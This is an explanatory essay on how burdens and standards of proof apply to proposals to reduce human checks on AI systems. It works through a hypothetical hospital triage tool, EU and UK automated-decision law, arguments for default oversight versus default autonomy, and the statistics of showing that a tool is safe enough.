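# Who should bear the burden of proof when human oversight of AI is reduced

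## What a burden of proof is and what a human check does

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply evidence for a claim and convince the decision-maker, or lose. Lawyers and philosophers have argued over such burdens for centuries, and the same argument now comes up whenever someone proposes that an AI system should act with less human supervision. A human check is a point at which a person must approve what a system does, can stop it, or later reviews it. Hospitals, armies, welfare agencies and AI companies all have such checks. Checks take time and money, and people often perform them badly, so there is steady pressure to reduce or remove them. Either the person who wants less checking must show that this is safe, or the person who objects must show that it is not. When the evidence is incomplete, the choice between these two rules can decide the outcome.

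In a hypothetical hospital, the emergency department uses an AI tool that assigns each arriving patient one of five levels of urgency based on symptoms, vital signs and medical history. A nurse confirms or changes every output before the patient gets a place in the queue. The head of the department proposes to remove this check because it delays the sickest patients and takes up the time of nurses, already in short supply, who could be treating people. A senior nurse objects that sooner or later the tool will send someone with a heart attack to the waiting room and nobody will notice. The hospital's safety board has to decide. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the tool. The developer, the company that built the tool, takes no part in the decision, though it holds much of the test data.

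### Who must bring evidence, and who loses

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), attributed part of the confusion around the term to treating them as one.

The burden of production is the duty to produce enough evidence for the question to be worth considering. If the department head brings only the developer's brochure, the board can send the proposal back without hearing the senior nurse. But if the department head brings a year of records in which nurses rarely changed the tool's output, the senior nurse needs to produce evidence too, such as the files of patients whom a nurse moved up the queue and who turned out to be gravely ill. This duty can pass back and forth several times in one meeting.

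The burden of persuasion does not shift, and it determines who loses if the board is still undecided after everyone has finished. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained that courts need such a rule because a judge cannot find that something "might have happened", so the doubt has to be resolved against one party or the other. A safety board has more freedom, since it can order a trial period or ask for more data. But the nurse is either at the desk or not while the board waits, so even postponing the decision favours one side. The American statute in *Schaffer*, which concerned the schooling of disabled children, addressed this explicitly with a "stay-put" provision that kept the child in the existing placement until the dispute was over.

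The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. American civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and "clear and convincing evidence" lies between the two. The hospital's board might be satisfied that dropping the nurse is probably harmless, or it might want to be nearly certain.

### When the burden changes the outcome

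Brian Schaffer's parents thought their Maryland school district's education plan for him was inadequate, and they wanted the district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the burden back on the parents because they were the party seeking relief. The US Department of Labor had once used a "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994).

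O'Connor thought the burden of proof would rarely matter because "very few cases will be in evidentiary equipoise". That is plausible for the ordinary civil standard but not for stricter ones, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose the board can put a number, *p*, on its confidence that dropping the nurse is safe, and that whoever bears the burden must convince the board to a standard of proof, *s*. If the department head bears the burden, the nurse is dropped only when *p* is above *s*. If the objector bears it, the objector must convince the board to the same standard that dropping the nurse is *not* safe, so the nurse stays only when 1 − *p* is above *s*, which means *p* is below 1 − *s*. The two rules therefore give different answers only when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. At the civil standard, *s* is one half, so the rules differ only at an exact tie. At a standard of 90%, they differ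 when *p* is between 10% and 90%, so the burden decides every case except those in which the board is close to certain. If the tool plainly misses heart attacks, for example, *p* is very low and the nurse stays under either rule.

A board can end up inside that range because it has plenty of evidence pointing both ways, or because it has hardly any. With a new AI tool, a lack of evidence is probably the more common reason, and the burden then also gives the side that would lose without evidence a reason to gather some. O'Connor accepted that a burden on school districts might lead them to put more resources into their plans and their evidence. The objection was that this money might otherwise go to teaching, and that the statute didn't specify which use was better. The hospital faces the same trade-off, since the staff who would run a careful trial of the tool also treat patients.

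### Presumptions

People often state a burden of proof as a presumption. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* (2022) starts from a conception associated with the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, that a presumption "must stand good until some sufficient reason is adduced against it". In *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, Crummey (2025) describes legal presumptions as practical instructions to a court on how to proceed until someone meets a given burden of evidence. If the safety board presumes that the nurse is necessary, the department head carries the burden of persuasion. Like the presumption of innocence, this presumption is rebuttable, because enough evidence will overturn it. Neither presumption is evidence, so the board learns nothing about whether the nurse catches any errors by presuming that the nurse is necessary.

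An irrebuttable presumption, despite its name, is a fixed rule rather than a way of handling doubt. Under section 50 of the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933*, courts in England and Wales must conclusively presume that no child under ten can be guilty of an offence. A prosecutor could not convict a nine-year-old even with a confession and a film of the deed. Similarly, if the hospital's charter said that no infant may enter the queue without a nurse's decision, the department head's records on infants would be irrelevant, however good they were, and the department head could only argue for a new charter. A good deal of effort can be wasted when one side thinks a presumption is rebuttable and gathers data, while the other would not give way whatever the data showed.

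### Approving, stopping and reviewing

The nurse at the desk approves each action before it happens, which engineers call having a human in the loop. The hospital could instead let the tool place patients directly while a nurse watches the queue on a screen and can move patients forward (a human on the loop). Or a nurse could review the week's cases every Friday (a human after the loop). *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes what each arrangement needs to be effective.

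Approval needs a person with the time, information and authority to refuse. Without these, the person only ticks a box and the process remains automated. The power to stop a system depends on whether the person watching can notice an error and act before it causes harm. A nurse can perhaps do this for a hospital queue, but a car's fuel injection is too fast for anyone. Review afterwards depends on whether the reviewer can detect the mistake and whether anyone can still undo it. Banks can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. A nurse who reviews the files after a patient has died cannot reverse the death, but the review may prevent another.

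Manheim and Homewood also separate two words that laws and policies tend to use interchangeably. They use "control" for operational measures, taken before or during an action, that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for after-the-fact review and policy-level supervision, which detect failures, repair them, or give managers a reason to avoid them. In these terms, the confirming nurse exercises control and the Friday reader exercises oversight. The nurse at the screen does some of both, since noticing a problem prevents a failure only if someone can act on it. Manheim and Homewood concede that the distinction can depend on where one draws the edge of the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line might count as part of the line or as an outsider overseeing it. Asking what the person can do, and when, is usually more informative than asking which word a document uses.

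### Four ways to reduce a check

Dropping the nurse outright is the most visible way to reduce oversight. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan did something like this with unemployment benefits. Without any human involvement, the state's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud and sent them questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found an error rate of 93%. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the alleged frauds turned out to be wrong. That is still a high error rate, and the comparison is rough because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from those that did not, but the gap is large. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

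The hospital might instead have the nurse confirm only a sample of the outputs. If it draws the sample at random, the board gets a fair estimate of how often the tool errs, but every error outside the sample reaches the queue. Nobody approves the outputs for patients outside the sample, so the check only monitors the tool in general. If the hospital sends the nurse only the outputs in which the tool reports low confidence, the nurse may catch many more errors per hour, provided the tool's confidence is low where its outputs are wrong. Any errors it makes with high confidence reach the queue unchecked.

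Human oversight can also be reduced less visibly, by keeping the nurse at the desk and doubling the number of patients. Every record still carries a nurse's confirmation, so an audit of the paperwork will find the check intact. Any burden of proof is hard to apply to this kind of reduction, because a burden attaches to a proposal and a hiring freeze can cause the reduction without anyone proposing it.

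Finally, a second AI system could replace the nurse as the checker. Software does not get tired, and it might catch more errors than the nurse does. The board would want to know how often the two systems go wrong on the same patients, since a checker built from similar records may miss the same errors as the tool. Even if they rarely failed together, a patient could not plead with the second system, and a bereaved family could not hold it responsible. Whether that counts against the proposal depends on whether the nurse was there only to catch errors or also to listen to patients and be accountable to families.

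### What the check is for

Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for which a regulator might want a person in the loop. The person may:

- correct the system's errors;
- act as a backstop when the system breaks down;
- give reasons for its decisions;
- protect the dignity of the people it affects;
- bear responsibility;
- stand as proof that somebody has done something;
- slow the process down;
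- keep a job;
- help users deal with the machine.

One person often serves several of these purposes at once, but the purposes require different powers. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining the result only requires understanding how the system reached it.

They also require different evidence. If the nurse is there to catch errors, the board needs figures on how many of the tool's mistakes the nurse corrects, how many new ones the nurse introduces, and how much harm each does. An overall accuracy rate will not be enough, because some errors only show up in context. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assumes blood transfusions are available when it rates a treatment's risk, so its rating fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A tool can also be accurate on average but consistently underrate the urgency of one group of patients,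 so the department head should bring results for each group as well as overall.

Such figures do not bear directly on responsibility. The board has to ask who answers for a patient's death once the nurse has gone, and whether that person or organisation could have prevented it. Keeping the nurse does not guarantee a good answer. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure and so shields those who designed, bought or deployed it. A nurse who has ten seconds per patient and signs every file fits that description fairly well. If the purpose of the nurse's check is to make someone responsible, a written commitment by the hospital or the developer to accept liability might support the department head's proposal more than another year of accuracy data would.

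A check may also give the affected person a hearing. According to an essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can grasp what is at stake for them. The essay adds, citing an old Supreme Court decision, that the person who hears the case must be the one who decides it. A nurse who merely types the patient's story into the tool provides no hearing by that test. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of the underlying argument from dignity. In the weak form, a human matters because of what the human does, such as taking in unusual circumstances or letting people contest a decision. The department head could answer an objection of this kind with a desk where any patient can ask a nurse to look again, plus evidence that patients know about it and use it. In the strong form, the presence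 of a human being is itself what shows respect, so no performance data for the tool could meet the objection.

The stated purpose of a human check is not always the real one. Crootof and colleagues warn that people defending their jobs often cite error correction, and a hospital may keep a nurse mainly to have someone to blame. They want rulemakers to say openly what the person is for. They suggest that a company that refuses to say, or misdescribes the role, might face fines or a presumption of bad faith in litigation. The safety board would do well to settle the nurse's purpose before it assigns the burden of proof, because until then neither the department head nor the senior nurse can know what they would have to prove.

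## Default oversight and default autonomy

Once the hospital's board has agreed on what the nurse is for, it still needs to choose a default. Under default oversight, the human check stays unless someone justifies removing it. Under default autonomy, the AI system may act alone unless someone justifies a human check. Neither default sets the standard of proof. A board might presume that the nurse is necessary but accept a one-page memo as enough reason to remove the nurse. It would keep fewer checks than a board that presumes the tool may act alone but would add a nurse after one missed heart attack.

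### What happens if nobody submits any evidence

Laws and company policies often call for "appropriate" human oversight, which is compatible with either default. The default determines what happens if neither the department head nor the senior nurse brings any evidence to the meeting. The hospital has default oversight if the tool still may not place patients without the nurse, and default autonomy if the department head can remove the nurse anyway.

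A hospital's default need not match its current practice. Under default autonomy, a nurse may have supervised the tool for years because nobody bothered to remove the post. Another hospital may have run its tool unsupervised for just as long, but if its board now applies default oversight to systems already in use, the hospital must assign a nurse unless someone makes the case for going without one. A hospital also has default autonomy if its board requires a form before removing any check but approves every completed form, regardless of its content.

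### Automated decisions in EU and UK law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK kept its own copy after leaving the EU. Article 22 covers decisions that software makes about individuals, such as refusing a loan. The former UK text, reproduced in the law firm Fieldfisher's *Article 22*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

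A bank that shows none of these may not leave the refusal to software, so Article 22 makes oversight the default. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, rejecting the argument that the word "right" meant the bar applied only when a customer invoked it. The burden of proof falls on the bank because the GDPR also requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance. Breaches can be expensive. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

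The bank's burden is rather odd from a safety point of view, because none of the exceptions depends on whether the software decides well. Ten years of excellent decisions would not by themselves let the bank remove its loan officers. If a customer gave explicit consent, Article 22 would not require a performance record, though other parts of the GDPR require organisations to assess risks. An organisation can therefore meet its burden under Article 22 without the kind of evidence the hospital's board would want.

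The UK has since changed its default for most decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply only to decisions made from 5 February 2026 onward. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, this reform and looser rules on reusing data are together the most material divergence from the EU's GDPR since Brexit.

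Under the new articles in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a British lender using ordinary financial data no longer needs one of the three exceptions, so its software may decide alone without anyone submitting anything. The lender still needs a general lawful ground for using the data, and Article 22C requires four safeguards. The lender must give people information about such decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old Article 22 already required the last three when an organisation relied on a contract or on consent, but they now provide most of the protection. A person once had to take part in the decision, but can now intervene afterwards if the customer asks. Otherwise, the software's decision stands.

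Human oversight remains the default in the UK for significant decisions that rest even partly on "special category" data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion and political opinions. Article 22B permits full automation of these decisions only if the person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision, or if a contract or a law provides the basis and there is also a substantial public interest of the kind that the GDPR already recognises. The article also bars full automation outright where the decision-maker relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new ground for processing data that covers purposes such as responding to emergencies and preventing crime.

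If the hospital were in England, its triage tool would probably come under the stricter rule, because it uses symptoms and medical histories, and because a place in the queue can matter a great deal to a patient. Someone with chest pain can't easily give explicit consent to automated triage, so the hospital would probably need both a law that authorised the decision and a substantial public interest.

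All this applies only if a decision is "based solely on automated processing", which Article 22A defines as a decision with "no meaningful human involvement". The article does not define "meaningful" and only requires whoever assesses the involvement to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about which cases do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Erskine-Fox reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

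Much depends on the word "meaningful", which is undefined. If a nurse's ten-second confirmation counts as meaningful, neither the restriction on health data nor the safeguards in Article 22C apply to the triage decision. A hospital would then have a legal reason to keep a nurse in the process even if the nurse never changed a decision.

### The EU's unfinished reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the Commission's wording, solely automated decisions would be "allowed when specific conditions are met". AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on such decisions.

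That rewording would probably matter less than its critics feared. As long as the list of conditions is exhaustive, an organisation that meets none of them is still not allowed to automate. The rewording would make a difference in borderline cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

The Commission's other change goes further and was meant to remove an obstacle in the current contract exception. If the exception is read strictly, automating a decision is not "necessary" when a person could make it, so an insurer would have to explain why its staff could not handle the applications.

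Governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change and accepted the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure from the Council's text. In April the Council's presidency explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) that its second draft preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. The Council's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the language of a right but added that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. Under that draft, the EU would keep oversight as the default but lighten the burden on organisations that want to avoid it. Some businesses wanted more change. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobby register,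 complained that the Council's second draft was practically the same as the current article.

None of this is law yet. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should have its own in February, after which the institutions can start negotiating. Parliament has many amendments to consider, and the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of MEPs. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 applies.

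### The argument for default oversight

Supporters of default oversight can argue that the people who want to remove a check usually control the system, its logs and its test results, while the objector may have only a worry and a few anecdotes. If the objector had to prove danger, the proposer could win by withholding evidence. The Commission reasoned similarly elsewhere in the omnibus. It proposed a lighter burden of proof for organisations that call someone's request for data excessive, because they have little access to the facts about that person's motives.

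This premise holds up better as a claim about who can *produce* the evidence than about who has it. Unequal access to existing evidence may justify only a duty to share it. The Supreme Court took roughly this line in *Schaffer*, pointing out that the statute already obliged school districts to share information with parents. In the hospital, the developer holds much of the test data and the nurses know best which errors they catch, so the department head may know less than either. But a duty to share doesn't produce new evidence. The senior nurse has no power to run a trial, whereas the department head can order one, or refuse to buy from a developer that keeps its data secret.

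The next premise is that a lost check is hard to restore. Once the nurses have moved to other wards, the hospital has to find the money and the staff again, and nurses who have stopped doing triage may have lost practice. A reserve roster would help the hospital bring nurses back at the first sign of trouble, but somebody has to notice that sign. The nurses' corrections were the hospital's main record of the tool's mistakes, and that record stops when the nurses leave. The hospital therefore needs another way to find errors, such as an audit of random cases, and it seems fair to ask the department head to provide one.

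Finally, nobody knows how the system will behave in new conditions. A year of good results shows the board how that version of the system performed with that year's patients, but it may be a poor guide to how the system would perform in an unfamiliar epidemic or after an update.

The obvious objection is that nurses also face unfamiliar epidemics. A more serious one is that there will always be conditions nobody has tried, so a board that accepted the premise without limit would be applying a presumption that no one could rebut, whatever the board called it.

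The reply to the first point is that nurses differ, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake on the same night, whereas a software flaw affects every patient who fits the pattern. The department head can answer the second point with a narrower proposal, for example that the tool act alone only for adults with common complaints, and only in the version the hospital tested, with a nurse deciding everything else. Uncertainty about new conditions is then a reason to limit the proposal, and the department head can still win.

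### The argument for default autonomy

The best-known formulations of default autonomy come from two American advocates of technological freedom, who were both writing about technology in general. The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in the mid-2000s as a rival to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. More argues that people who propose restrictions should bear the burden of proof, because the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity. In his view, they should rely on available science instead of popular fears and count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as well as the harms it would prevent.

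The policy analyst Adam Thierer defends a similar position in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should generally be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. Neither More nor Thierer rules out all restrictions. More would consider them where the potential harm is both probable and severe enough, and Thierer allows precaution against some harms, such as immediate and catastrophic ones.

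Applied to human checks, the argument starts from the fact that keeping the nurse certainly means paying a salary and making patients wait for a confirmation, while dropping the nurse only might cause harm.

The savings alone don't seem to settle who should bear the burden, because if they are so certain, the department head can easily present them to the board, which can count them under default oversight. But making a case takes time. A large hospital may use hundreds of automated tools, many of them trivial, and a duty to justify each one could stop small improvements that nobody has time to defend. The people who would have gained also tend to be absent from the argument. A patient who waited an extra twenty minutes because of a check will probably never know it, whereas the family of a patient whom the tool misjudged may well find out. These are decent reasons to exempt minor decisions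 from default oversight, but they are weaker for triage, where a single proposal is important enough to justify a hearing.

The second premise is that the feared harm is unproven. More and Thierer worry, with some reason, that people can always imagine another disaster. If a department head had to refute every imaginable failure, the objector would never lose.

Michigan's automated fraud findings in unemployment benefits show the danger of relying too heavily on this premise. Their errors were "unproven" until the audit, and by then the state had already taken people's money. A lack of proof means little if nobody has looked for errors. Defenders of autonomy can answer that the objector should at least have to name a specific way the tool might fail and give some reason to think it could happen. That is a fair demand, but it is a burden of production, which the senior nurse could meet with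 three patient files, and it does not settle who bears the burden of persuasion.

The third premise is moral. In a free society people do not need a licence for everything they do, and whoever wants to stop them owes them a reason. On this view, a company that automates its own accounts should not have to justify doing so to anyone.

A hospital's tool mostly puts other people at risk, and they did not choose it. When a welfare agency automates its decisions, the presumption of liberty arguably favors citizens over the agency, since it traditionally protects them from the state. Article 22 of the GDPR likewise grants a right to the person affected by the decision.

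A defender of default autonomy could reply that nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Drivers need a licence, but they endanger pedestrians every day without proving each journey safe, and courts make them pay if they hurt someone. This approach protects people through remedies afterwards rather than permission beforehand, so the protection is only as good as the remedies. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a lender's software has to learn that software made the decision, get a person to look at it, and have some prospect of changing it. The safeguards in the UK's Article 22C are meant to provide this. They would do little for a patient who died in the waiting room, so default autonomy is easier to defend for loans than for triage.

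### Extending autonomy in steps

Many people who dislike both defaults would give a system more autonomy in stages, as its record supports it. The hospital could begin with a nurse confirming every output. If the record is good, the tool could place patients with minor injuries by itself while a nurse watches the queue, and later it might handle a wider range of patients. Each step gives the board evidence for the next one, at a smaller risk than removing the nurse all at once.

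California has used this arrangement for driverless cars. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. It can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, after a car operated by the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver but let it keep its permit to test with one.

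If nobody submits evidence, the system stays on its present step. The stepwise position is therefore a form of default oversight in which the proposer asks for less at a time. Supporters of autonomy may regard it as a concession presented as a compromise, but unlike plain default oversight, it offers them a known route to less supervision. To provide that route, the board has to say in advance what record would justify the next step. Otherwise the tool can perform well for years while the nurse stays, because nobody defined how well it had to perform.

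Opponents of autonomy worry that a series of small steps can lead to an arrangement the board would never have agreed to. Each proposal removes only a little checking compared with the month before, so none looks alarming. The board can guard against this by comparing each new step with the original arrangement as well as with the previous step. It also has to decide how far results from one step apply to the next. Success with sprained ankles is weak evidence about chest pain, and results from a period when nurses were correcting the tool may not show what happens without them.

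### Starting with no advantage on either side

Another view is that the board should start neutral, weigh the likely benefits of dropping the nurse against the likely harms, and choose whichever option looks better.

Let *p* again be the board's confidence that dropping the nurse is safe. Let *B* be the benefit if it is safe and *H* the harm if it is not, both relative to keeping the nurse. The board should drop the nurse when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*). If the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, the board needs to be more than 90% confident. If the two are equal, it needs to be more than 50% confident. This threshold doesn't depend on who made the proposal. A neutral board can therefore require much more confidence for triage than for appointment reminders, without any presumption about human checks in general.

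This is attractive when the board has decent estimates of all three numbers. When nobody submits evidence, *p* is just what the members already believed, and a board of software engineers may well start from a different number than a board of nurses. Those beliefs then act as an unstated default that nobody can challenge.

The board could avoid some of this by doing its own investigation. Or it could make each side prove its own claim, so the department head would have to show that the savings are real and the senior nurse would have to show that the danger is. But an investigation can be inconclusive, and both sides can fail to prove their claims. Even postponing the decision favours one side, so at that point the board could be strictly neutral only by tossing a coin.

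## How strong the evidence for removing a check should be

A board can work out its standard of proof from what its mistakes would cost. Suppose that dropping the triage nurse would save the hospital $200,000 a year, but an unsafe tool working alone would do $4 million of harm a year. If the board drops the nurse and the tool is safe, the hospital gains *B*, the $200,000. If the tool is unsafe, the hospital loses *L*, which is the $4 million less the savings, or $3.8 million. A neutral board should drop the nurse only if its confidence that this is safe exceeds *L*/(*L* + *B*), which here is 95%.

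The economist Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, derived an equivalent rule for hazardous chemicals. In Page's example, an anti-nausea drug is worth $300 million to the women who take it, but would do $1 billion of damage if it caused birth defects. Wrongly allowing the drug would cost a net $700 million and wrongly restricting it would cost $300 million, so courts should favour the drug only if it is more than 70% likely to be harmless. The ordinary civil standard of 50% would be right only if the harm were exactly twice the benefit. The legal scholar Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, similarly argued that a licensing examiner should be surer of someone who will transport hazardous substances than of an ordinary driver.

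The board will not know *L* and *B* precisely. If *L* is 10 times *B*, the threshold is 91%, and if it is 30 times *B*, the threshold is 97%. The higher threshold cuts the doubt the board can tolerate from 9% to 3%, which may mean a much longer trial. The formula also assumes that the board can weigh the purposes of the check against each other, so it can't be used to answer someone who thinks the hospital owes it to every patient to have a human involved.

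A tool's safety is also a matter of degree, measured by an error rate that the board doesn't know. Suppose the board would accept up to one severe error in 10,000 patients, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the tool makes one in 100,000 and a 20% chance that it makes one in 1,000. The tool probably meets the limit. But the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities, is about one in 4,800, roughly twice the limit, and this average determines how many patients the board should expect to be harmed. Page warned that asking whether a risk is "more likely than not" below the limit tends to make decision-makers too lax when the possible harm is large compared with the benefit.

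### What is left for the burden to do

If the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a separate burden of persuasion seems redundant. The burden mattered in the earlier arithmetic because both sides had to meet the same standard, which left a wide range in which neither could. Setting the threshold this way removes that range. If the department head needs to show a 95% chance that removal is safe, the senior nurse needs to show only a 5% chance that it is not. For this reason, Kaplow treated the default as "immaterial" except for settling ties in his analysis of decisions to permit future conduct.

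This seems right as long as the board already has its evidence. But Kaplow's article sets the burden of production aside, and Kaplow notes that the threshold also affects how much evidence the parties generate. Suppose a good demonstration has made the board members 97% confident in the tool before they meet. That is above the threshold, so they remove the nurse without testing the tool. Yet a 3% chance of losing $3.8 million a year is an expected loss of $114,000 a year, so a trial that settled the question could be well worth paying for. A rule that the board will not consider a removal without a trial makes the department head run one, however confident the members are.

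Such a rule can also cost too much for minor tools, as defenders of default autonomy would expect. Kaplow points out that when applying for permission is costly, only people with enough to gain will apply, and a stricter standard deters good proposals along with bad ones. The case for a burden of production therefore also depends on the stakes, but it is not defeated by the objection that the threshold has made all burdens unnecessary.

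### How many clean cases

Suppose the board defines a severe error as sending someone who needs immediate treatment to the waiting room, and wants to be 95% confident that the tool does this less than once in 10,000 patients. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no severe errors in *n* independent cases would be 0.9999ⁿ. That falls to 5% when *n* is about 30,000, so the board would need about 30,000 cases without a severe error. More generally, *n* cases without an error put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If one severe error occurs, the board needs about 47,000 cases for the same bound, and if two occur, about 63,000.

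A department that sees 200 patients a day would take five months to see 30,000. Someone also has to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient, because a case counts as error-free only if an error would have been detected.

The board should also fix the number of cases beforehand. If the department head plans for 30,000 but can extend the test to 47,000 after seeing one error, a tool right at the limit has about a 7.6% chance of passing at either point, rather than 5%. Good tools can also fail the test. One that errs only once in 50,000 cases, five times better than the board requires, still has a 45% chance of making at least one severe error in the first 30,000.

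The 95% in the rule of three is based on how often a bad tool would pass the test, while the 95% in the cost formula is the probability that this particular tool is safe, which also depends on what the board had reason to believe before the test. Suppose a tool either never makes severe errors or makes them in exactly one in 10,000 cases. If the board starts with even odds, 30,000 clean cases raise the probability that the tool is safe to about 95%. If the board starts with only a 20% chance that the tool is safe, perhaps because most similar tools have failed elsewhere, the same cases raise it to about 83%, and the nurse should stay. Kaplow argues that ignoring such prior odds would be harmful in decisions about future conduct, just as doctors would go wrong if they read a test without considering how common the disease is.

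### Compared with what

The limit of one in 10,000 usually comes from how well the hospital does now. The comparator is whatever the board measures the unsupervised tool against. Suppose that out of 100,000 patients, a nurse alone would make 30 severe errors, the tool alone 20, and the nurse and the tool together 8. The hospital already has the two working together, so dropping the nurse would add 12 severe errors, even though the developer could truthfully advertise that its tool makes fewer than a nurse alone. When a board is deciding whether to remove a check, the natural comparator is the arrangement the hospital would be giving up, though a hospital that was about to lose its nurses anyway could reasonably choose a different one.

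The board may be willing to let the tool alone do slightly worse than the pair, since the nurses it frees could save lives elsewhere. It can then ask for non-inferiority, a standard used in clinical trials. The department head has to show that the new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is 4 severe errors per 100,000 patients, the upper end of the plausible range for the increase in severe errors must be below 4 per 100,000. This is much more demanding than failing to find a difference, since a small enough trial can easily miss a real one.

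Severe errors are so rare that the trial would have to be very large. Suppose a better version of the tool matches the pair's rate of 8 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of showing this at 95% confidence, with a margin of 4 in 100,000, the hospital would need about 620,000 patients in each group, which would take 17 years. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of patients needed. The hospital could pool its data with others, or it could measure something more common, such as how many urgent patients start treatment late, provided that late treatment is a good guide to severe errors. Otherwise the department head may be tempted to ask for a wider margin. The board should judge that request by what the hospital gets in return for the extra errors, because the difficulty of the trial doesn't affect how many errors are acceptable.

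### Cases that count for less

The rule of three assumes independent cases, but patients who arrive on the same day are not quite independent because they may share a flu outbreak or a faulty thermometer. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is how strongly errors within a group correlate. If the 30,000 patients came in daily groups of 200 and *r* is only 0.02, they count as about 6,000 independent cases. The upper bound then rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 2,000.

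Changed conditions are harder to correct for. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A clean record over the summer gives the board rather little evidence about winter, and no standard formula corrects for the difference.

Software updates break the same assumption. Strictly speaking, the count restarts with each update. If the developer updated the tool every month, each version would be used on about 6,000 patients, and the board could never show an error rate below one in 2,000. A sensible compromise is to run the new version on the old cases. Where it gives the same answers, most of the earlier evidence probably carries over, and doctors can review the cases where the answers changed. But a new version can match the old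 one on every past patient and still fail on a kind of patient the hospital has not yet seen.

### The evidence trap

A more basic problem is that while a nurse corrects the tool, patients' outcomes show only how the two perform together. If the tool makes 20 severe errors in 100,000 patients and the nurse catches 12, the hospital's records will show 8, but the board needs to know about all 20 to decide whether to remove the nurse. The tool also looks safer the more errors the nurse catches. The board could see how patients fare without the nurse only by removing the nurse, and it wanted the evidence before doing that.

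The least dangerous way to get this evidence is to have the nurse assess each patient without seeing the tool's answer, which the hospital records and later compares with the nurse's. Doctors who don't know which answer came from the tool can judge the disagreements. They should also review a sample of the agreements, because the nurse and the tool may have missed the same thing. If the nurse normally works with the tool's advice, withholding it can cause harm, since in the example a nurse alone makes 30 severe errors rather than 8. The hospital can avoid most of that harm by showing the nurse the tool's answer once the nurse has recorded a decision, and letting the nurse change the decision.

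This method shows what the tool would have decided, but not what would have happened to the patients as a result. If the nurse overrules the tool and moves a patient forward, nobody learns whether a doctor would otherwise have spotted that patient in the waiting room. People may also behave differently once the nurse is gone. Doctors might become more watchful, and patients might learn which symptoms to mention to be seen sooner.

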